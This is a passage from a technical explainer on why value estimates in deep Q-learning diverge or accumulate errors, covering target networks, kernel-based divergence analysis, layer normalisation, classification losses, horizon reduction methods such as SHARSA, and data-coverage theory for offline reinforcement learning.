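| Network size | Small: 53% | Larger: 67% |
| Prioritised replay | None: 52% | Strongest: 77% |

The two-state example shows the effect of multi-step returns. With an n-step return, the target for state 1 is γⁿ × 2w. When γ is 0.9, this target is below w for n of 7 or more, so w shrinks even if training never updates state 2. With γ at 0.99, this requires n of at least 69.

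Prioritised replay trains more often on recorded steps with large TD errors, which moves the training data further from the proportions in which the agent visits states. The result for network size surprised the researchers, who had expected a larger network to behave more like a table, with less unwanted generalisation. Larger networks still scored best, so shrinking them was not an attractive fix.

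Agents with soft divergence generally played poorly, but some runs with estimates around 1,000 still scored reasonably well because the estimates ranked the actions roughly correctly. These percentages are now outdated, since they come from small networks without the normalisation layers that many later critics use, but the directions of the effects remain informative.

A much smaller experiment suggests which recorded steps make value estimates unreliable. In *Qgraph-Bounded Q-Learning*, Hoppe and Toussaint (2020) trained a tiny critic on every subset of four recorded steps, with ten random starts for each. Its estimates were almost perfect for steps that ended a run, and nearly as consistent where the data contained a path to an ending. They varied most for steps that led into a loop with no recorded way out, like state 2. Nothing in such data ties the estimates to a return the agent received.

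### Target networks

The most common protection is a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that DQN uses to compute its targets. DQN refreshes the copy at fixed intervals, while many actor-critic methods move it a small fraction of the way towards the current network after every update. In both cases, raising an estimate no longer raises its own target straight away.

In the Atari runs, methods that bootstrapped from a target network were the most stable. Using the target network only to select the action, and the current network to evaluate it, reduces overestimation, but the current network's estimates still feed into their own training targets. Soft divergence occurred in 33% of runs with this method.

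A target network slows the growth but does not remove its cause. In the two-state example with a copy every 100 updates, w approaches 1.8 times its old value before the copy changes, so it grows 1.8-fold per 100 updates instead of 2,200-fold, still without limit. Mathematicians have proved that some methods with target networks are stable, but the proofs that *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) describes depend on further conditions. One covers nonlinear functions under regularity and conditioning assumptions, and another covers linear functions with more parameters than necessary.

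### How an update can raise its own target

The two-state example diverges because an update at state 1 raises the estimate for state 2 twice as much. To ask the same question of a network, we need to know how much an update at one input changes the output at another. The neural tangent kernel measures this. For inputs x and x′, it multiplies the sensitivity of the output at x to each weight by the sensitivity of the output at x′ to the same weight, and adds up the products:

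k(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂Q(x)/∂θᵢ) × (∂Q(x′)/∂θᵢ)

A small training step that raises the output at x by an amount proportional to k(x, x) also changes the output at x′ by an amount proportional to k(x, x′). In the two-state example, the sensitivities are 1 and 2, so k(state 1, state 1) = 1 and k(state 1, state 2) = 2.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the kernel to write one update of all the Q-values, for small steps, as

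new Q ≈ Q + α K D (TQ − Q)

Here α is the step size, K holds the kernel for every pair of inputs, D holds the share of each state-action pair in the data, and TQ holds the targets. In the triad, K represents function approximation, D represents off-policy data, and TQ represents bootstrapping. These terms multiply, so their effects can't be assessed separately.

The formula also gives a condition that guarantees the errors will shrink, at least if the kernel stays fixed. Every state-action pair must appear in the data, and updates to all the other pairs must together have only a small effect on its value. At a γ of 0.99, that combined effect can be at most 1/199 of the effect of the pair's own updates. Achiam and colleagues called the condition extremely restrictive. A network that doesn't meet it won't necessarily diverge, but its errors are no longer guaranteed to shrink.

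They also described how over-generalisation makes extrapolation error worse. When a network that generalises too broadly raises its value estimates for recorded actions, it also raises them for unrecorded ones. Bootstrapping then feeds that increase back into the targets for the recorded actions.

### When the loop diverges

Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, call this feedback self-excitation. Take one recorded pair x, and let x* be the next state together with the action that the policy would choose there. An update towards the target widens the gap if

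γ k(x*, x) > k(x, x)

In the two-state example, the left side is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the right side is 1. Multiplying the difference of 0.8 by the step size of 0.1 gives the 8% growth per update.

For a whole dataset, both sides become tables of kernel values. Yue and colleagues subtract the second table from the first and compute the eigenvalues of the result. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, some pattern of errors across the dataset grows with each update, so training diverges. They call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM).

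The proof assumes very small steps, no target network, and a stage of training at which the kernel's shape and the chosen actions have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues observed such a stage in all their test environments but could not explain why it occurs. In one run with plain gradient descent, they fitted a line to the inverse of the value estimate between steps 450 and 500. When extended, the line reached zero at step 605, the same step at which the network's numbers broke down. With Adam, the optimiser that most engineers use, the theory predicts slower growth, with estimates from a three-layer network rising with the cube of time. The measured estimates matched this prediction.

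The kernel also shows why actions far from the data are dangerous. An update can change a network's output more at a distant input than at the input being trained on. In an ordinary network with two inputs, Yue and colleagues found that a small increase in the output at (0.1, 0.2) raised the output at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. For very large inputs, such a network behaves like a linear function, so a change of slope near the data becomes a large change far away. When values diverged, the policy's chosen actions also moved to the edge of the permitted range, such as full torque on a motor. Raising the value of a recorded action then raises the value of full torque by more, and that value is used to compute the next target.

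### Layer normalisation

If the problem is that updates affect distant inputs too much, changing the network may work better than restricting the policy. Layer normalisation takes a hidden layer's outputs for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. With d units, the resulting vector has a Euclidean length of √d, however extreme the input. The network usually rescales the numbers afterwards, but an extreme input can no longer make them arbitrarily large. In the two-input test with layer normalisation, the effect of an update was largest at the updated point and faded with distance.

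Yue and colleagues tested this on offline datasets of simulated walking and running robots, keeping only a random share of the recorded steps. With 1% of the steps, the value estimates of every method diverged, including methods that keep the policy near the data or make the critic pessimistic. Adding layer normalisation raised the total score of conservative Q-learning on nine tasks from 50 to 300, but it made little difference with the full datasets. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, did not stop the divergence.

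In a maze task, layer normalisation eased the trade-off in penalising a policy for leaving the data. Without it, a weak penalty let values diverge after early progress, while a strong one kept the agent from getting out of the maze. With layer normalisation, the weak penalty gave stable values and good scores. According to *Priors Matter* (2025), Gallici and colleagues have since shown theoretically that layer normalisation helps stabilise deep Q-learning.

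Batch normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation over a batch of different inputs, has had more mixed results. It made Q-values swing widely in the tests by Yue and colleagues, perhaps because recorded actions and the policy's own actions have different statistics. Later designs put both kinds of action into one batch so that the same statistics apply to both. With that change, *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from batch normalisation than from layer normalisation on 55 simulated control tasks. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) still finds settings where batch normalisation causes divergence.

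### Predicting a range instead of a number

Recent work has also changed the critic's loss. With a squared error, the gradient with respect to the critic's output is proportional to the error, so an error of 1,000 produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as an error of 1. In a feedback loop, growing errors therefore produce growing updates.

A classification loss divides the range of possible values into bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each. The critic's value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. A popular version called HL-Gauss spreads each target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve. With five bins between 0 and 1, a target of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the bins centred on 0.5 and 0.7 each get about 41% of the probability, those centred on 0.3 and 0.9 get about 9% each, and the lowest gets almost none. Training reduces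 the cross-entropy between these target probabilities and the critic's.

Palenicek and colleagues proved that the gradient of this classification loss with respect to the network's outputs never exceeds √2 in length, however wrong the estimate is. The gradient of the squared error has no such limit. When they replaced the classification loss in their critic with a squared error, the gradients grew about tenfold over training, and performance dropped. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports that adding a categorical loss was crucial to its method.

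The bins also stop estimates from growing without limit, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest bin. But a critic with bins from 0 to 100 can still predict 95 where the true value is 5. The designer also has to know the range of values beforehand or rescale the rewards to fit the bins. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) lets the critic learn the range during training. This method matched HL-Gauss on most continuous-control tasks and did better on some.

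Classification can help for reasons unrelated to bootstrapping. *Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to the critic of a language model that was learning to solve mathematics problems. The critic's predictions became better calibrated, and the model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.7. With a critic that used the same bins but put the whole target in a single bin, the model scored only 14.9, so the gain did not come from the larger output layer. The targets were the final results of complete responses, with no discounting and no bootstrapped estimates, so these gains are not evidence about feedback between estimates and targets.

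### Can critics do without target networks?

A target network doubles the memory needed for Q-networks and delays learning, because the targets come from old estimates. If normalisation breaks the feedback, the target network might be unnecessary. Yue and colleagues removed it from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy method that also rewards the actor for varying its actions. In two simulated walking tasks, SAC then scored near zero, but adding layer normalisation made it perform as well as the original.

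A broader test was less favourable. In *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), removing the target network from DQN with layer normalisation lowered average performance over the whole of training by 10% across 15 Atari games. The paper also cites studies in which methods designed to work without a target network improved when researchers put one back.

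One solution keeps an old copy of only the last layer, a tiny part of the network, and shares the rest between estimates and targets. It then adds further last layers, each of which learns from the previous one's targets, so that the network learns several successive Bellman updates at once. With nine of them, it outperformed DQN with a full target network by 6%. The full copy therefore seems unnecessary in these games, but some delay between estimates and targets still helps.

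### How far the problem is solved

In simulated robotics, engineers can now train large critics that would once have been unstable. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines batch normalisation, a classification loss and fixed limits on the size of the weights, in networks at least five times larger than usual. It outperformed strong alternatives across more than 60 tasks in 10 simulators, with nearly the same settings throughout. It also trained a walking policy for a real humanoid robot in about 20 minutes of simulation, compared with three hours for a standard on-policy method.

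On fast simulators, FlashSAC makes only two updates per 1,024 new steps, which gives errors few chances to feed back. But it was also stable on slower simulators with one update per step, so the low update rate cannot be the only reason for its stability. Kim and colleagues still describe instability as worsening with more state and action dimensions and with larger networks.

Without these protections, large critics still often diverge. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a stress test on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, training SAC with critics of 2,048 units per layer and four updates per step.

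A safeguard stopped any run whose critic loss exceeded 100 million or whose average value estimate exceeded one million. Within 80,000 steps, it stopped 17 of the 32 runs with plain critics and none of the 32 runs that used the same random seeds but added layer normalisation.

Layer normalisation made training more stable, but returns were lower. In the 15 pairs where the guard stopped neither run, the median return was 85 with layer normalisation and 252 without. These runs lasted only 80,000 steps, compared with the million that Palenicek and colleagues used, so the normalised critics may only have been learning more slowly.

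The size of the networks and batches mattered a great deal. With standard networks of 256 units per layer and smaller batches, the guard stopped none of 24 runs within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. At that rate, it stopped all ten runs with the wide networks. Finishing training was weak evidence that a run was stable. In a larger group of 64 runs with plain wide critics, the guard stopped 31, and the estimates in 30 of the other 33 were still climbing when training ended.

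## Why do value estimates get worse as tasks get longer?

Normalisation and bounded losses can keep a critic's estimates from growing without limit, but the estimates can still be badly wrong on long tasks. As in the column of three states, the final reward affects the first state's estimate only through the estimates for the states in between. Each estimate contains the errors of all the later ones, plus a small error of its own.

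### How errors add up along a path

Consider an agent that follows one fixed path of H steps, without discounting. At each step, the residual e is the TD error with its sign reversed:

eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so their residuals are all zero. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava et al., 2026) shows that the critic's error at any step is exactly the sum of the residuals from that step to the end of the path. This holds for any critic at any point in training, as long as the value of the final state is known.

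If every residual is 0.01, the estimate for the first state of a 1,000-step task is wrong by 10. If the residuals are independent, with a mean of 0 and a typical size of 0.01, they partly cancel, and the typical error is √1000 × 0.01, or about 0.32. The TD loss, which is the average squared residual, is 0.0001 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell an error of 0.32 from an error of 10. In a 10-step task, the same loss would mean an error of only 0.1 at most.

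Discounting limits this accumulation, as it limits the bias from taking a maximum, but a long task needs a γ close to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 received 1,000 steps away is worth only 0.00004. With γ at 0.999, it is worth 0.3677, and wasting one step lowers this to 0.3673. The critic's estimates must be accurate enough to distinguish these two values, which differ by 0.0004, but at this γ a constant error in its targets can grow to 1,000 times its original size.

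In a blog post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, the reinforcement learning researcher Seohong Park contrasts this with next-token prediction, the task on which developers first train language models. The target in next-token prediction is the token that comes next in a recorded text. A wrong prediction for the 500th token does not change the target for the 499th, so errors do not accumulate in the targets, however long the text is. (A model can still compound its mistakes when it writes a long text after training.) Park estimated that current Q-learning does not readily scale to problems with more than about 100 "semantic decision steps", meaning meaningful choices rather than individual motor commands.

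### The combination lock

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a task that is hard only because it is long. The task, a "combination lock", has H states in a fixed random order, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the other sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the last state. Outcomes are not random and there is no discounting, so the agent only has to learn H correct actions.

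They trained two versions of DQN, one with the usual 1-step targets and one with 64-step targets. In a lock with 4,096 states, the 64-step version passes information from the goal to the start through about 64 estimates instead of about 4,096. Both versions used double Q-learning, layer normalisation and a target network, and learned from data that covered all states and both actions evenly.

As the locks grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the success rate of 1-step learning fell faster than that of 64-step learning. Both methods had similar TD errors, but 1-step learning had much larger errors against the true Q-values, and those errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

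Such errors ruin the policy because the action values are large but differ only slightly. In the first state of the largest lock, the correct action is worth −4,095 and the wrong one −4,096, so an error of more than 1 in the estimated difference can reverse the choice.

The dataset for 64-step learning made this choice easier. A run that began with a wrong action continued with 63 more wrong actions, so the target for that action in the first state was −4,159, and the gap between the right and wrong actions grew from 1 to 64. This may account for part of the difference in success rates, but it cannot explain why the errors of 1-step learning grew with distance from the goal. Xu and colleagues later used a version of the lock in which every action after the first is correct in each recorded run, and 1-step learning still accumulated errors.

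### One billion transitions

The lock is an artificial problem, so Park and colleagues also ran a large study on four simulated robotics tasks. In one, a robot arm has to move eight cubes to given positions. Two others are versions of the puzzle Lights Out, in which the arm presses buttons on a board with 20 or 24 buttons until they match a given pattern. In the fourth, a humanoid robot has to walk through a giant maze. The agent gets no useful reward until it reaches the goal it was given, which can take more than 1,000 steps.

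Scripts generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places, without access to the test goals. The largest dataset for each task had one billion transitions (recorded steps), about 1,000 times the usual size.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out other common causes of failure. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images, so the agents did not have to learn to interpret images. To limit distribution shift, they left out test goals that might have required behaviour unlike the data. The agents learned offline, so poor exploration could not be the cause. To check that the data was varied enough, they used the same scripts to generate data for easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, and standard methods generally did well there.

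None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. The methods were plain imitation; implicit Q-learning (IQL); SAC+BC, which is Soft Actor-Critic with a penalty for departing from recorded actions; and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns values without bootstrapping. All four scored 0% on the eight-cube task. On the 20-button puzzle, the three methods with a value function scored between 16% and 19%, almost entirely because they reliably reached one of the five test goals and never reached the others.

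Every network already had layer normalisation, and the bootstrapping methods had target networks, to protect against divergence. Park and colleagues then tried nine further changes to SAC+BC, including networks of up to 591 million parameters, Transformers, ten critics instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training. Several of these helped in the maze, and larger networks helped somewhat elsewhere, but none improved results across all the tasks. An even larger network with a lower learning rate might have done better, but the 591-million-parameter runs already took eight days each, and Park and colleagues do not consider a method scalable if it needs unlimited computing power.

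### Fewer estimates in the chain

Only shortening the horizon helped substantially across the tasks. The simplest way is to use n-step returns, as in the 64-step version of DQN. After n recorded rewards, the target adds the critic's value for the action a that the current policy would take next:

target = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₜ₊ₙ, a)

A constant error b in each target now accumulates to b/(1 − γⁿ) instead of b/(1 − γ). For the cubes and the maze, γ was 0.999 and n was 50, so the error accumulates to about 20b instead of 1,000b. For the puzzles, n was 25.

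Long tasks also make the policy harder to learn, even if the values are perfect. The right next step in a maze depends on much more of the layout when the goal is at the far end than when it is 50 steps away. Park and colleagues therefore designed SHARSA, which shortens the horizon for both the values and the policy by dividing the policy into two levels.

SHARSA trains two policies and a value function on n-step segments of recorded runs. The high-level policy learns to propose subgoals from the current state and the final goal by imitating where the runs went n steps later. The low-level policy learns which recorded action was used to get from one state to another n steps later. The value function learns how useful each subgoal is, using a target that adds the n recorded rewards to the value of the segment's last state. Because this target uses the average value of the behavior in the data,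 it doesn't take a maximum over noisy estimates.

To act, the agent samples 32 subgoals from the high-level policy, keeps the one with the highest value, and uses the low-level policy to choose an action towards it. Choosing among samples avoids using the critic's gradient, which isn't meaningful for a button that is either on or off. A variant called double SHARSA also samples 32 actions at the low level and keeps the one with the highest value for reaching the subgoal, as estimated by a second value function.

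The table gives success rates in per cent with a billion transitions. The maze figures show success after one million of the five million training updates.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| CRL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 62 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Two-level imitation | 27 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
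| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 48 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 59 |

The two versions of SAC+BC used the same networks and the same kind of loss, and differed mainly in the length of their targets. Longer targets raised the success rate from 16% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 5% to 82% in the maze. Longer targets made no difference on the cubes, but dividing the policy into two levels did, even without a value function.

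Only SHARSA and its variant made real progress on all four tasks, and they mastered just one, the 20-button puzzle. No method reached the fifth test goal of the 24-button puzzle. On the cubes, SHARSA did worse with a billion transitions (21%) than with 100 million (36%). N-step returns and SHARSA also assume that short stretches of the data are close to optimal. If the recorded robot moves aimlessly for 20 steps before it picks up a cube, an n-step return counts those steps against the first action, and SHARSA's low-level policy learns to copy the aimless movement. Double SHARSA relaxes this assumption somewhat because it chooses among low-level actions.

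### Horizon or number of states?

Poor data coverage could explain the same failures, even if errors did not accumulate. Adding an object to a task makes it longer, but it also multiplies the number of states. A board of 16 buttons has about 65,000 patterns, one of 20 has about a million, and one of 24 has about 17 million. If we divide a table into 100 squares, two cubes can stand in about 10,000 arrangements and eight cubes in about 10¹⁶. If so, long tasks fail because no dataset can cover them. Theorists have proved that, in the worst case, the data required grows exponentially with the horizon. The coverage check does not rule out this explanation for the hard tasks, because a dataset that covers two cubes well may still cover eight poorly.

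The combination lock is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. Its number of states grows only linearly with its length, and the data cover every state. 1-step learning still gets worse as the lock gets longer, so length alone can cause the problem.

The results on the 20-button puzzle also suggest that the long horizon is the main obstacle. A billion transitions contain roughly ten million button presses, so ten million transitions contain about 100,000, or one for every ten possible patterns on the board. SHARSA reached 95% success with the smaller dataset. Its networks must have generalised to many patterns that the data barely included, so incomplete coverage was not the main obstacle. SAC+BC stayed at 19% or below even with a billion transitions.

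However, the comparison between 1-step and n-step returns does not isolate a single cause. With longer targets, more of each target comes from recorded rewards and less from the critic's value estimates for actions that the policy chose. This also reduces extrapolation error, which may explain some of the improvement.

The coverage explanation is much stronger on the eight-cube task. The data contain about ten million cube moves, but there are roughly 10¹⁶ possible arrangements. SAC+BC with n-step returns scored 0% with every dataset, and SHARSA did no better than two-level imitation with a billion transitions. If value errors were the main obstacle, shortening the chain of value updates should have helped.

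*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) identified another cause, which lies in the policy. Recorded runs have no goal labels, so researchers usually treat a later state in the run as the goal. A distant goal reveals little about the next action. For example, three objects can reach the same final arrangement in up to six orders, so the arrangement does not show which object the robot should pick up first. A policy trained on such examples learns to depend less on its goal.

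One experiment separated this effect from the difficulty of long tasks by giving trained policies a perfect planner that always supplied a nearby subgoal. All policies faced the same test, but imitation policies trained on more distant goals still did much worse. The drop was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning. The large drop for imitation may explain why two-level imitation, whose low-level policy is given only nearby subgoals, did so much better than plain imitation on the cubes.

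### Longer targets from imperfect data

Researchers who followed up this work in 2026 mostly accepted that errors accumulate and looked for a way around the assumption of near-optimal data. Xu and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the cost of that assumption. If L is the TD loss and A is the average advantage of the recorded actions inside the targets (negative when they are worse than the policy's own), then:

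(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

If H is 1,000 and L is 0.01, 1-step targets make the second term 0 and give an error of about 3.2. With 50-step targets and the same loss, the error falls to 1.1 if the recorded actions are worse than the policy's by 0.001 on average, but rises to 9.8 if they are worse by 0.01. The residuals behind the first term partly cancel, but the poor actions behind the second all push the estimate in the same direction.

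Experiments show the same trade-off. *DEAS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 1-step and n-step versions of flow Q-learning (FQL) on six groups of manipulation tasks, with n set to 4 or 8. The n-step version did worse on four of the groups, including the two easier puzzles, where it scored 36% and 19% compared with 44% and 32% for the 1-step version. It did better on the two groups with the longest tasks, which use three and four cubes.

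Another limit remains for any choice of n. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a learning objective uses only fixed-length segments, optimal and suboptimal policies can become indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data.

Alternatively, the critic can evaluate a whole sequence of actions, called a chunk. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) explains that the target is almost the same as an n-step return, but the critic's input includes every action in the chunk instead of only the first. A poor fourth action then lowers the value of that chunk rather than the value of every plan that starts with the same action.

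Chunking also has drawbacks. The agent commits to several actions in advance and cannot react if something goes wrong, so even a perfect chunked critic may undervalue a state. The critic also has more possible actions to overrate. For an arm with seven joints, a chunk of five actions has 35 numbers, and the search for the highest value covers all of them. Kim and colleagues limit this overestimation by training their critic as in IQL, without using the actor's choices.

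Song, Park and Lee (2026), in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning*, train a 1-step critic and a chunked critic, but use only the 1-step critic to guide the final policy. The 1-step critic's loss is the usual TD loss plus β times a penalty for differing from the chunked critic. In their analysis, without the penalty, random errors with variance σ² in the updates can accumulate to a squared error of σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 500σ² when γ is 0.999. A β of 0.001 reduces this to about 250σ², but adds a quarter of the chunked critic's squared error and a term that combines the two errors. A large β removes almost all of the accumulated noise, but passes nearly all of the chunked critic's error on to the 1-step critic.

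On six groups of manipulation tasks, the combined method succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 38% for FQL with 1-step targets, 35% for FQL with n-step targets, and 57% for a version with chunks. With four cubes, the combined method succeeded 82% of the time and 1-step FQL 17%. In mazes, 1-step FQL did better, succeeding 49% of the time compared with 35% for the combined method. Song and colleagues attribute this to the constant small corrections that walking requires, which make chunks hard to learn and the chunked critic unreliable.

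Other methods decide separately for each recorded action whether to trust it. Xu and colleagues draw several candidate actions from a model of the behaviour policy and compare their estimated values with that of the recorded action. If the recorded action's value is at least as high as the best candidate's, the target continues through it to the next reward. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses a value estimate. The method outperformed 1-step, n-step and chunked learning on long robotics tasks, although most of its targets covered only one or a few steps, so choosing which targets to extend seems to matter more than extending all of them. The choice still depends on the critic, so if the critic overrates a poor recorded action, the target will continue through it.

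*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the 1-step target and adds penalties when estimates many steps apart contradict each other. In a deterministic problem, for instance, the best possible return from a state cannot be lower than the rewards along a recorded stretch starting there plus the discounted value of the state where the stretch ends. This holds even when the recorded actions are poor, so the method can use long stretches without treating them as good examples. When outcomes are random, the inequality holds only on average, so a lucky run can push an estimate too high.

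*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) replaces the recorded stretch with a predicted one. Its model takes a state, an action and a number n, and generates a state that the agent's current policy might reach n steps later. The target therefore reflects the current policy instead of the one that gathered the data. The model generates the distant state directly, so it doesn't have to feed its own predictions back into itself n times to compute a target.

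The model helped most where the recorded behaviour was poor. On 25 tasks with noisy data, it gave an average success rate of 39%, against 23% for both 1-step targets and multi-step targets taken from the dataset. On 25 long tasks, it averaged 22%, against 13% for multi-step targets from the dataset and 5% for 1-step targets. But in the giant maze it succeeded only 10% of the time, while targets from the dataset reached 46%. Chung and colleagues note that their model can also extrapolate beyond scarce data, so it may replace errors in the values with errors in the predicted states.

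### Doing without the chain

All of these methods still bootstrap. Park argues in a blog post that shortening the horizon reduces the problem only by a constant factor. If n stays at 50, a task 50 times as long has as many estimates in its chain as the original task had with 1-step targets.

CRL avoids the chain by learning from complete trajectories. It trains a network to distinguish states that came later in the same trajectory from states picked at random, and the resulting score ranks actions in the same way as a Monte Carlo estimate. CRL worked far better than 1-step TD learning in the maze, although results varied widely between runs. But its scores describe the policy that gathered the data. On the puzzles, where the data came from random button presses, CRL did no better than IQL.

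*Transitive RL* (2025) applies divide and conquer to goal-reaching tasks. The shortest route from A to C is at most as long as the shortest routes from A to B and from B to C combined, so the algorithm can build the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones. If it splits each route in half, 1,000 steps require about ten levels of combination instead of 1,000 successive estimates, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The approach depends on path lengths that add up, and many rewards lack that structure.

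Park also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including programs for Go and language models that solve mathematics problems, rely on fresh data from the current policy rather than 1-step Q-learning. With fresh data, an algorithm can use long real returns without bias from an older policy's actions. Physical robots can't generate millions of runs as easily as game programs can.

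### What the scaling studies measure

Two studies of value-based learning seem at first to contradict Park's pessimism. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) measured how much data an agent needs to reach a given return on simulated control tasks. With more updates per recorded step, the agent needs more computation but less data, and the amount of data falls towards a minimum along a power law. Curves fitted to small experiments predicted the results of larger ones. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) extends this work to how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more updates.

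These studies measure the resources needed to reach a chosen score on a task the method can learn. A fitted curve can predict how much data that score requires only if some amount of data is enough. Park and colleagues asked whether more data would make a longer task learnable at all. On the 20-button puzzle, the success rate of 1-step SAC+BC stayed between 16% and 19% as the dataset grew from one million to one billion transitions.

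## How much of the environment must the data cover?

On the eight-cube task, even a billion recorded steps included only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so any success had to come from generalisation. Theorists' estimates of how much data is enough in such cases depend on how well the data cover the states that policies can reach and on which functions the network can represent.

### A measure of coverage

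The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient, C. For a given step of a run, take the probability ν(s, a) that some policy is in state s and takes action a. Divide it by μ(s, a), the share of the data that this pair makes up. C is the largest such ratio over all pairs, steps and policies:

C = max ν(s, a) / μ(s, a)

In the column of three states, only 10 of the 1,000 recorded steps were in s3. The policy that walks straight down is always in s3 at its third step, so C is at least 100. If the average squared error over the data is 0.0001, the average at that step can be up to 100 times larger, or 0.01, which raises the typical error from 0.01 to 0.1. If the data lack a pair that some policy can reach, C is infinite, and accuracy on the data does not limit the error at that pair.

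Even a learner with a separate table entry for every state-action pair needs about C recorded steps. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with two environments that differ only in the reward at one state, which is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The learner cannot tell them apart until that state appears in the data, which takes a million steps on average if the state makes up one recorded step in a million.

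### What the network must be able to represent

Most guarantees for large problems concern fitted Q-iteration, a simplified version of offline Q-learning. The algorithm uses its current Q-function to compute a target for every recorded step, fits a new Q-function to all the targets, and repeats. Each new Q-function comes from a set F of candidate functions, such as all the functions a given network can represent.

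The function class F is realizable if it contains the true Q-function of the best policy. It is complete if, for every function f in F, it also contains the Bellman update of f, the result of putting f into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Completeness matters because each round has to fit the update of the current function, even when that function is wrong.

The two-state example of divergence is realizable but not complete. Its candidates have the form (w, 2w), which includes the true values, (0, 0). But with γ = 0.9, updating (1, 2) gives (1.8, 1.8), which doesn't have that form. If both states are weighted equally, the closest candidate is (1.08, 2.16). Each round therefore raises the estimates by 8%, even with unlimited data from both states.

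Adding candidate functions to a complete set can make it incomplete. A set that contains only (0, 0) is complete, because the update of (0, 0) is itself. Adding the incorrect function (1, 2) makes the set incomplete, because the update of (1, 2) is (1.8, 1.8), which is not in the set. Similarly, a bigger network is at least as likely to be able to represent the true Q-function, but it may also represent new functions whose updates it cannot represent.

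*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) reports that when completeness holds and C is finite, fitted Q-iteration can get within ε of the best return using a number of samples polynomial in C, the horizon, 1/ε and the logarithm of the number of candidates. This bound does not include the number of states, and F can be very large because squaring the number of candidates only doubles its logarithm.

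### Coverage in many dimensions

This guarantee is useful only if C is moderate, and in high-dimensional problems it often isn't. A tree with 4 actions at each of 20 steps, in which every sequence of actions leads to its own leaf, has 4²⁰, or about 10¹², leaves. An agent that acts at random reaches a given leaf about once in 10¹² runs, but some policy reaches it every time, so C is about 10¹². Gathering the data differently can't lower C, because visiting some leaves more often means visiting others less.

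Small differences between policies also multiply across features. Suppose a state has 100 independent on/off features, and each is on 50% of the time in the data but 60% of the time under a new policy, a ratio of 1.2. The state with every feature on is then 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁷, times as likely under the new policy as in the data.

Here, the maximum ratio overstates the problem because the new policy would almost never reach the state where it occurs. Averaged over the states the new policy does reach, the ratio is only about 50. But each added feature raises this average by 4%, so with 1,000 features it is about 10¹⁷.

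### Good coverage can still be insufficient

The data in the two-state example were sufficient, but fitted Q-iteration used them badly. An algorithm that looked for the w whose estimates come closest to satisfying the Bellman equation would have found the correct value, w = 0. In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that in some other problems, no algorithm can learn from a reasonable amount of data, even with good coverage and a realizable F. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

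The example is like a building with a huge number of rooms. The agent starts in the lobby and makes only one choice that matters. Action 1 leads to W, which is worth 3/8 (ignoring discounting). Action 2 leads to a random open room, and from there to X, worth 1, or Y, worth 0. The building also has sealed rooms, which no policy can reach. Nothing about a room shows whether it is open or sealed.

```
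lobby -- action 1 --> W (3/8)
lobby -- action 2 --> open rooms ----> X (1) or Y (0)

        (no way in)   sealed rooms --> Z (?) or Y (0)
```

The agent might be in either of two kinds of building:

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rooms that are open | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from an open room | 1/4 | 1/2 |
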